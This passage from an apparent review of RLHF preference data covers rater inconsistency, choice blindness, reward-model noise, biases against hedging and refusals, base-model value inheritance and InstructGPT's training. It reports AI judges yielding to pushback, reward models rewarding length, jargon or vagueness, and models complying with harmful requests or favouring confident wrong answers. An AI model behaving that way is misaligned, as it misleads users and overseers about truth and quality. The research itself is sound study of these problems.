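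Their results on harm are more directly relevant to what a model learns to refuse. Three pairs of PluriHarms prompts had the same meaning in different words. When the same rater scored both versions, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100, and a reworded version 0. The less consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

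Random noise would not push the average in one direction. However, part of the link may be arithmetic, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to differ by 15 points. A consistent rater can also be wrong about harm by overrating it every time. Ghafouri and colleagues say they do not know whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

They argue that better statistical models would not fully correct for the noise, because such models still treat a rating with no opinion behind it as a weak opinion. They also argue that inattention alone does not explain the contradictions, which persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and subject. Screening raters would be difficult, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Repeating every item would be expensive,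 but they think repeating a small subset would be informative. They concede that nobody knows how common the problem is in the most widely used training datasets, which rarely include two ratings of the same output by the same person.

Pooled judgements can be stable even when individual ones are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its ratings into random halves and compared the preferences in each. The reliability was about 0.97 out of 1. This fits the earlier formula for flipped labels, in which random reversals shrink a majority but leave it on the same side. The test can't detect a bias that all raters share, because that bias would appear in both halves.

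Stability also depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were, rather than which was better. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. Yet different raters agreed only weakly about similarity of meaning, at 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Each rater seems to have applied a consistent standard that differed from other raters' standards. Ghafouri and colleagues warn of the same problem with words like "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Asking raters the same question twice does not reveal such differences, because each rater gives consistent answers.

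### When someone swaps the answer

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with the option you rejected. Psychologists first demonstrated it in 2005 with photographs of faces. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested it on the kind of comparison used in RLHF. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public Anthropic dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed the chosen response alone and asked why they had chosen it. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected response instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

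Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. Wu used language models to sort the written reasons by which response they described, then checked the results by hand.

| What the written reason did | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Pointed out that this was not the chosen response | 9.0% |
| Described the response the person had chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the response shown in its place | 21.0% |
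| Was too vague to match to either | 35.5% |

In one case from the third group, a participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star. The page then showed a response stating that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

A participant who missed a swap may still have chosen well. They made their choice before the swap, with both responses in view, and ordinary training uses that first choice. In a third of cases, people went on to give reasons that fitted their real choice (second row of the table), which also suggests that the choice was not a poor one. Some participants may not have reported a swap because the two responses were almost equally good, in which case either choice would have been reasonable.

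People may also notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked which pictures they had swapped, participants identified enough others to bring the total to 92%, and rarely picked unswapped pictures by mistake. Their pupils also widened, a common sign of surprise, at swaps they had not reported. Nine of the ten people who never objected said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. An earlier replication with faces, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found a similar gap. Participants reported 16.9% of swaps immediately, but 75% of participants had reported a problem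 by the time they answered a general question at the end.

Photographs are probably easier to remember than paragraphs of AI text, so the 92% may not apply to Wu's task. But some of Wu's participants also seem to have noticed swaps without reporting them, since nine who had reported none described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that noticing makes no difference to a training pipeline if the rater stays silent, because the wrong label remains either way. That is true where something, such as a software fault, has actually altered the label, but it does not mean the original labels were wrong.

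The experiment is better evidence about raters' explanations than about their choices. Some developers ask raters to justify their verdicts, and over half of the justifications from Wu's participants were either vague or fitted a response the person had rejected. Professional rating screens often keep both responses visible, which should help. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, little better than chance, and this less prominent result is more informative about the choices. Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with its raters about 63% of the time.

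Wu also tested fifteen AI judges from eight providers, since AI feedback is an obvious alternative to human raters. Each judge chose between two responses and explained its choice. The next message calmly attributed the opposite choice to the judge and asked for more detail. Nine judges accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. When Wu first asked the judges for only a verdict, four of them accepted the false attribution significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges still caught nearly every false attribution, presumably by rereading the two responses.

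Open disagreement changed judges' verdicts far more often. When the message named the judge's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better, the median judge switched 91.4% of the time. This result is more relevant to systems in which a judge discusses its verdict with a person or another model than to ordinary AI feedback, where the judge gives one verdict and nobody argues with it.

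### How much bad labelling a reward model hides

Wu's third experiment tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. He trained two small models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the 160,800 comparisons in the same Anthropic dataset, after reversing 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the labels at random. He then measured how often the reward model scored the preferred response higher on unaltered comparisons, and by how much on average.

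The average lead fell by half when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy hardly changed, dropping in the smaller model by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%. The formula for flipped labels explains why. When raters prefer one response 60:40, reversing 25% of labels, a share between Wu's two figures, halves the reward gap, but the preferred response still scores higher. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss a large loss of signal.

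The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Wu again reversed 30% of the labels, this time choosing either the pairs with the largest score difference or those with the smallest. Errors on the clear pairs left most of the signal intact, but errors on the close pairs nearly destroyed it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, slight preferences were also the ones people most often failed to repeat, so random reversal may understate the harm from real inconsistency.

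Wu then used the damaged reward models for best-of-N selection, with 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the selected responses with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. The benefit of selection shrank as more labels were wrong and disappeared when half were reversed. Yet every damaged model gave its selected responses higher scores as N grew, so selection seemed to be working according to those scores. Labels reversed half the time carry no information, and the model trained on them tended to rank responses by length.

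The 91% from the first experiment is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, and none of these tests used errors that raters had actually made. Wu also notes that commercial reward models are much larger and may tolerate more errors, as the larger of his two models did.

### Confident wording and missed errors

The lighthouse example assumed that raters prefer a confident wrong answer when they don't check it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, using the language models of the time.

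To find out what an overall quality rating captures, researchers had one group of Prolific workers score 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria the workers thought important. The texts included summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. A second group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the request had said lowered it much less.

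The raters were paying attention. When the researchers slipped in answers to a different prompt, raters scored them below the proper answer more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these answers as less factual, although they had been instructed to judge truth independently of the request. A bad first impression seems to have affected how they judged accuracy.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write with either authority or caution, and in either simple or complex language. Workers judged 1,500 of these texts. Because a change of tone might also change the real error rate, the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error. Workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts than for cautious ones. Workers also found more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts in the normal style, whereas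 the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Overall quality scores rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Better answers may also sound more confident, so this does not show that raters reward confidence itself. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence, although the researchers knew what they were looking for and call their labels useful rather than unbiased. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than another company's model at the same quality rating, but the two models differed in too many other ways to identify the cause.

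### How well raters check facts

More recent studies measure how accurate raters are when their only task is to check facts. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 Prolific workers to judge whether sentences from Google's Gemini were accurate. The workers could search the web, and they rated about 25 sentences an hour. Their judgements matched the labels of more careful raters 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict on each sentence, from an average of 5.5 ratings, matched those labels 80.6% of the time.

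If five such raters made independent errors, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority did worse, which suggests that raters often misjudge the same sentences, where extra votes help little. Practice helped more than extra votes did. Individual accuracy reached 82.7% in a later round with the same pool of workers, although weaker raters may also have dropped out by then. An AI fact-checker with a search tool was right 87.7% of the time on the original task.

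The workers also put too much trust in the AI's conclusions. Jain and colleagues showed some workers the AI fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. Their accuracy rose from 71% to around 85% where the AI was right, but fell significantly where it was wrong. Showing only the search results and quoted evidence improved accuracy where the AI was right and did not reduce it where the AI was wrong. The evidence did not help more practised raters, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

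People miss errors even when labelling datasets built for error detection. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled as consistent with their source. The researchers reviewed possible errors suggested by a language model and found inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that a fact-checking AI agent matched the correct verdicts on long factual answers more often than human raters did. It suggests time and fatigue as reasons, which is plausible, but it tested neither. Careful ratings are harder to get for long texts, even with payment. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers spent almost £800 on crowdworkers' ratings. They screened participants, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing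 an attention check, but only 24% passed. They concluded that crowdworkers are unsuitable for subjective judgements of long texts. The length of the material may explain why these workers were less attentive than those of Hosking and colleagues.

In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters assessed legal writing of different quality levels either by comparing two texts or by scoring one against a rubric. Comparisons identified the better work more reliably, even though they took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for rubric scoring. But about 66% of the raters' success above chance was associated with length. Longer legal answers may be better, since exceptions and careful reasoning take space, though a rater who looked only at length would achieve much of the same success.

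### Beliefs about the model and the strain of the work

Raters' preferences may also depend on what they think the model can do. Suppose a car can take a fast road along a cliff or a slower one inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly and worse if it makes mistakes, so a person's preference depends on how well they expect the car to drive. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such beliefs change people's ratings.

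Participants were told that their choices would help improve a self-driving car. One group first watched the simulated car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people, and the analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence.

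People who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the probability that the one who saw the crash is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other is. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no video, so the study does not show how far either video moved people from their usual preferences.

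Dandekar and colleagues also simulated the effects on training, using an agent in a small grid with a goal and a cliff. The agent learned from artificial preferences based on different assumptions about how often it would act at random. It usually performed best when the assumption was correct. For example, when it acted at random half the time but the preferences were based on the assumption that it never did, it learned to walk too close to the edge. They therefore recommend showing raters typical, unselected behaviour from the current model before collecting preferences.

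The study used driving clips, so applying its findings to chatbots is an inference. A rater who has just seen a chatbot invent several dates might prefer the hedged answer about the lighthouse, while a rater who considers the chatbot reliable might accept "1861".

Strain on raters might also bias their ratings, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk proposed. They expect strained raters to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over ones that move on to advice. The strain could come from safety work or from distressing conversations in the preference work itself. The evidence that such work is harmful comes mainly from content moderators, and there is little direct evidence about preference raters.

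Raters who share an employer and a schedule may also change their judgements together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of just 0.1, their ratings are as informative as those of about 48 independent people.

They make five predictions and propose an audit. The most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation grows with exposure to distressing content, but only companies have the work histories needed to test it. Auditors with access to timestamps could look for drift within a session or after a run of sensitive prompts. Stable ratings, after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, would count against the hypothesis. Outsiders can instead test finished models for the predicted excess of validation, which should appear on prompts about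 trauma or loneliness and be weakest on neutral questions. Even a positive result would be ambiguous, because a company may have trained its model to be comforting on purpose.

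## Audits of preference data and reward models: what the ratings reward

Unlike random errors, a preference shared by many raters produces a consistent pattern in the data. Researchers look for such patterns by comparing the responses raters chose with the ones they rejected, or by giving a trained reward model responses that differ in a known way and comparing the scores. Neither kind of audit requires access to the raters.

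### How to read a preference dataset

Many audits start from a list of suspected preferences, such as for length or flattery, so they cannot find one that nobody thought to list. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method that first extracts features from the data and then identifies which ones raters like. They applied it to seven public datasets after filtering out questions with objectively correct answers.

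The method first uses an embedding model to turn each response in a pair into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtracts one set of numbers from the other. People can't interpret the resulting difference directly, so a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild each pair's difference from 32 features, using only about four for any one pair. This restriction pushes each feature towards a single recurring contrast, such as one response using emojis and the other not.

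Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the contrast in a phrase. To check the phrase, a second model uses it to judge 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if those judgements correlate with the feature's values.

Finally, a regression estimates how each feature relates to the raters' choices:

P(raters choose A) = logistic(a + b × feature + c × difference in length)

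The logistic function comes from the Bradley–Terry model, and the last term accounts for any general preference for longer or shorter answers. The researchers report the result as a change in win rate, which is A's predicted share of wins when A has more of the feature minus its predicted share when B has more, at the same length. Because they shuffled the order of the responses, a change of −14 points means a response with the feature beats one without it about 43% of the time.

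On average, these features achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over chance in predicting raters' choices. The figure was 93% for LMArena, a website where visitors enter their own prompts and vote between two models' answers. It was only 30% for HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Wu and Siththaranjan and colleagues also used, so much of what those raters responded to remains unexplained.

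### What a dataset can measure

Raters can only express a preference about something that differs between the responses they compare. If both answers about the lighthouse state a year without hedging, the comparison can't show whether the rater prefers hedged answers. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences (the ways its paired responses differ) from its expressed preferences (the differences that predict raters' choices).

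How a developer generates the responses largely determines what the ratings can measure. The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets both instructed raters to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, and on subjects such as abortion these answers differed mainly in whether the model engaged with the question at all. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers and was instructed to express diverse values, so the answers differed in content, for example in whether they mentioned social justice. A developer who wants ratings about honest doubt has to make sure that some pairs of responses differ in it, and can check this before paying for any ratings.

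An expressed preference can also be misleading. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points of win rate, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that raters objected to the topic's irrelevance rather than to environmentalism. People had asked for outfits for a formal event or help building a website, and one of the answers brought up sustainability unprompted. A reward model could still learn from these ratings to penalise mentions of sustainability on prompts where it is relevant.

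### What raters rewarded

The table gives some of the larger effects for helpfulness, refusal and expressed doubt. PKU-SafeRLHF is a dataset built for safety training, and the Tülu 3 mixture is the preference data for the Tülu 3 assistant.

| Behaviour | Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| | Community Alignment | Gives direct, practical suggestions | +36 |
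| | Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| | HH-RLHF | Gives advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| Refusal | LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| | HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| | PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| | Tülu 3 mixture | Fulfils a request that breaks content guidelines | +10 |
| Expressed doubt | HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
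| | LMArena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| | PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| | PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |

The preferences about helpfulness are the most consistent. Across the datasets, raters tended to choose direct, relevant answers with visible structure. But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment raters preferred paragraphs to lists, and individual raters differed more on this feature than on any other.

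Raters in different datasets judged refusals differently. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF raters marked down answers that helped with harmful requests, while LMArena raters marked down refusals more than any other feature the method found. In the clearest LMArena examples, one model declined to write sexual or otherwise disturbing fiction, the other wrote it, and the user who had requested it voted for the model that complied. In Coyne's distinction, such a rater is judging whether they got what they wanted rather than standing in for the model's designers. The dislike of refusals also extends beyond harmful requests. In the user experiment *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. Explaining a refusal made it more acceptable, but participants still rated it below a made-up answer.

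The HH-RLHF result on doubt is weaker support for the lighthouse example than it seems, because the feature combines admitting doubt with dodging the question. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a different embedding model, the closest feature was expressing confusion or lack of knowledge instead of giving a substantive answer. Response B in the lighthouse example admits doubt but still gives a usable range, so raters who dislike evasion might accept it. The PRISM raters penalised both evasion and excessive certainty. The filtering also removed most questions like the lighthouse one, so these figures mainly describe open-ended conversation.

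Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model may nevertheless learn to avoid any sign of uncertainty, even though raters may just have wanted a helpful answer wherever one was possible. If the 14-point penalty applied to the lighthouse question, raters would prefer the confident guess by 57 to 43. With ideal training at β = 10, that preference would raise the share of confident guesses from 30% to 88%.

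### When datasets with different preferences are combined

Developers often train on several preference datasets at once. To compare them, Movva and colleagues had a language model mark the same features in 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on LMArena and Reddit, where the preferences come from users' votes, and lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena raters strongly favoured an informal tone, while PRISM raters disliked it, which was the largest effect in that dataset.

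Pooling two preference datasets could give a reward model a preference about refusals that matches neither group of raters. In HH-RLHF, a response that declines a harmful request wins about 57% of the time, while in LMArena a refusal wins about 34% of the time. If the datasets contributed equal numbers of these comparisons and the reward model could not tell them apart, it would learn a slight preference for compliance, with refusals winning roughly 46% of the time. Different proportions would change that rate, so the choice of how much of each dataset to include can determine what the model learns to refuse.

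In practice, a reward model can partly distinguish the datasets because its input includes the prompts, which differ. This difference creates another problem, which *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes as confounding. HH-RLHF raters applied only one criterion to each prompt, so the data do not include what a rater looking for helpfulness would have chosen on the harmlessness prompts, and a reward model has to extrapolate. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an earlier audit of HH-RLHF, found that the dataset lacks a clear concept of harmlessness and has quality problems. By then, developers had used it to train more than 200 models.

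Later tests support Siththaranjan and colleagues' finding that the result depends on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), reward models trained only for helpfulness did best on standard helpfulness tests. Those trained only for harmlessness did better on adversarial tests, including one of factual accuracy, in which some answers look helpful but are misleading or poor. Harmlessness ratings may therefore make reward models somewhat more cautious about plausible answers than helpfulness ratings do.

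How preference data are combined and selected also affects the language models trained on them. *AutoMixAlign* (2025) combined a helpfulness dataset with a safety dataset. Ordinary training on the combination significantly reduced scores on a helpfulness benchmark, whereas giving the two datasets equal weight worked about as well as the paper's own adaptive methods. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) found that direct preference optimisation on all the available data performed much worse as conflicts in the data increased. Selecting comparisons to filter out conflicts largely prevented this.

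### Changing the labels

The regression results are correlations, so LMArena raters may have objected to refusals themselves or to the apologies and lectures that often come with them. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a feature caused the raters' choices. They add that a reward model can learn a feature that only accompanies the real cause.

They then ranked the LMArena pairs by the strength of the refusal feature and reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the highest-ranked pairs, so that the refusal became the preferred response. The two LMArena releases they used had about 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so the reversed labels were probably a small fraction of the total. They fine-tuned one reward model from Llama 3.2 3B on the original labels and another on the altered ones, and tested both on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models.

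Trained on the original labels, the reward model picked the right answer on 8.9% of the safety questions, where random choice would give 25%. This is so far below chance that the model must have learned from the labels to favour the wrong answers. With 1,000 labels reversed, accuracy rose to 46.2%. Performance on the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

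This is stronger evidence than the correlations because only the labels changed, so the prompts, responses and starting model cannot explain the improvement. The experiment shows that a small group of ratings can change how a reward model scores responses to unsafe requests. It does not show why people voted against refusals, and the model trained on the altered labels still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The researchers also did not train a chatbot with the reward model.

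LMArena turns its votes into a public ranking, so the same 1,000 labels also affect how people compare finished models. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ranking scores with the labels reversed, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer who chose between models by their original scores would have favoured models that refused less often.

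### Hedged and emphatic wording

An earlier audit looked at factual questions, which Movva and colleagues left out. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project with questions about national capitals. They phrased the responses in 30 ways, some plain, some emphatic ("I'm certain it's") and some hedged ("I think it's").

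| Wording | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 |
| Emphatic | 0.82 |
| Hedged | −1.86 |

The wording alone produced these gaps, so they do not reflect differences in accuracy. The researchers looked for the cause in four datasets used to train the reward model, one of them synthetic. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They chose plain texts slightly more often than emphatic ones.

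Raters therefore penalised hedges but did not favour emphasis. This is still a bias towards confidence, because readers take plain statements as confident. In a separate experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people decided whether to rely on an AI system's answer or look it up. They relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and looked up about 90% of the hedged ones.

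The bias in the reward model looks much larger than the bias in the data. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged responses would mean raters choose the plain one about 360 times as often as the hedged one. The small difference in the datasets corresponds to a gap of less than half a point. Training may have exaggerated the raters' dislike of hedges, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The datasets contain longer texts, in which a hedge is one feature among many, whereas the reward model has little else to score in a response of a few words.

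Zhou and colleagues also compared successive versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 models. The base versions hedged more often than they used emphasis, and the RLHF versions did the reverse. This is consistent with ratings causing the change, but the versions also differed in other ways. These models date from 2023 or earlier, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that all the newer reward models it tested scored unhedged wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports further evidence of this bias.

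### Rewriting responses to vary one feature

Natural responses differ in many ways at once. To isolate single features, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used GPT-4o to rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. Since rewriting can itself change a text in other ways, they had the model rewrite each altered answer again to remove the feature. They then compared these two versions, both of which the model had rewritten.

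The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature. Three people judged every pair, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the choices of four reward models trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected from random choice.

The rate of disagreement varied widely between features. It was only about 15% for lists, because people usually liked the structured version too, which the reward models favoured 89.5% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, because they favoured these features far more than people did. Vagueness here means making many general claims and few specific ones, which is different from an honest hedge. A reward model can therefore penalise "I'm not sure" and still reward an answer that is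 too vague to be wrong.

The disagreement rate partly reflects noise in the human verdicts, since a different three people can easily give a different majority. But the reward models also differed from people on a second measure. Across the five features, having more of the feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one response used lists, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The slight preference for jargon may partly reflect other differences between the responses, since an expert answer is likely to contain both technical terms and better information. People rejected the jargon more often when it was the main difference between two versions of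 the same answer. The reward models seem to have learned to give higher scores to jargon itself.

The researchers then added training pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. Disagreement fell most for vagueness, by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, by 17.1. It rose by 4 to 5 points for lists and flattery, because the reward models had not favoured these features more than people did and the extra pairs overcorrected the models. As with the reversed LMArena labels, changing the comparisons changed what the reward model rewarded, but a developer has to know which features people actually dislike.

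### What a reward model inherits from its base model

These experiments show that ratings shape a reward model, but they don't show that ratings are its only source of preferences. The language model it is built on has already learned associations from its training text. If those associations survive, two developers who start from different language models can end up rewarding different things, even with identical ratings.

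Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten public reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. Tokens are the words and word fragments from which a model builds text, and each vocabulary had roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them. Of two reward models from the same developer, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "love", while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest.

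Both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that such words appear mostly in the harmful, rejected examples in preference data, so the reward model learns to penalise the word instead of the abuse. A chatbot trained on such scores might avoid harmless requests that mention these groups, although the researchers did not test this.

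The base model was not the main influence on the overall rankings. In an analysis of what made two reward models' rankings similar, closeness on a public leaderboard had a weight of 0.69, compared with 0.05 for sharing a base model. The ten models also differed in their training data and methods, so this comparison could not isolate the effect of the base model.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured the effect more precisely. They took words about agency (such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (such as "love" and "family") from a dictionary that psychologists had validated. With 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing.

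The two groups' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the rankings were normally distributed, a random draw from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The groups therefore overlap considerably, but the gap is visible among the top answers, which matter most when training pushes a model towards high scores. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models.

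The same split appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models assigned to these words. Even the versions that Google and Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions showed it, so earlier preference training cannot fully explain it.

To test whether ratings could remove the gap, the researchers trained reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same comparisons and training procedure for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first, then stopped closing about a third of the way through training. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection, more data left a smaller final gap, and the two models came close together only with roughly 100,000 comparisons. The source of the comparisons had little effect.

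That amount was not enough for every base model. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and it still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another team trained Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models on more than 630,000 comparisons, and a large gap remained between them too. However, that team's method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may also preserve the base model's values.

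Christian and colleagues tested reward models on one-word answers to very general questions, which ordinary preference data rarely cover. A reward model probably relies more on its base model for such questions than for prompts like those its raters judged. The researchers did not test hedges or refusals, so it is unknown how much of a reward model's preference for or against them comes from its base model.

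## Training experiments on helpfulness and refusal

To find out how much a reward model's preferences change a chatbot, researchers have to train the chatbot and examine its answers. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a large project of this kind in 2022 but gave raters very different instructions about harmful requests.

### InstructGPT: helpfulness first

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a base model with up to 175 billion parameters, into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 raters through Upwork and Scale AI. Applicants took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote replies to delicate prompts. Those who passed ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. To save money, OpenAI usually had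 only one rater judge each prompt.

The raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening does not seem to explain the agreement. The second group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first did, so the model had learned more than the quirks of the people who trained it. Both groups, however, came from the same small labour market.

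Ouyang and colleagues gave raters different rules in training and evaluation for cases where a helpful answer might be false or harmful. When labelling training data, raters had to put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluation, they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks, but could still favour a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were low. The researchers write that the evaluation rule reflected what they really cared about, but that applying it in training would have required difficult decisions, which they postponed.

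Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 received a prompt with worked examples. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. InstructGPT was fine-tuned on both example answers and raters' rankings, so these comparisons measure their combined effect. A comparison with a model fine-tuned only on the example answers comes closer to isolating the effect of the rankings, and raters preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time.

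Truthfulness also improved, even though it ranked below helpfulness in training. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. One likely reason is that these raters, unlike the lighthouse rater, had the source text on screen and could see when a summary added something.

The results for toxic language are what one would expect if raters had rewarded doing as the user asked. When a prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when a prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The model with only supervised fine-tuning was the least toxic, but raters liked its continuations least, possibly because they were very short or broken.

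Early in the project, Ouyang and colleagues also asked raters whether each output was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how somebody might use the output, and instead had raters mark specific features, such as violent content or insults to a protected group. The need to speculate may also contribute to the unstable harm ratings in later studies.

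Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps the model's greatest limitation is that it usually follows an instruction even when the result could cause harm. They considered refusals as a remedy, but warned that a model might generalise too far and refuse harmless requests.

InstructGPT also hedged too much on some easy questions. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers had told raters to reward humility about what a model knows, and they suspect, but did not test, that the reward model learned to favour hedging in general. If they are right, written instructions to raters can overcorrect the bias in the lighthouse example.

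### Anthropic's assistant: two sets of judgements

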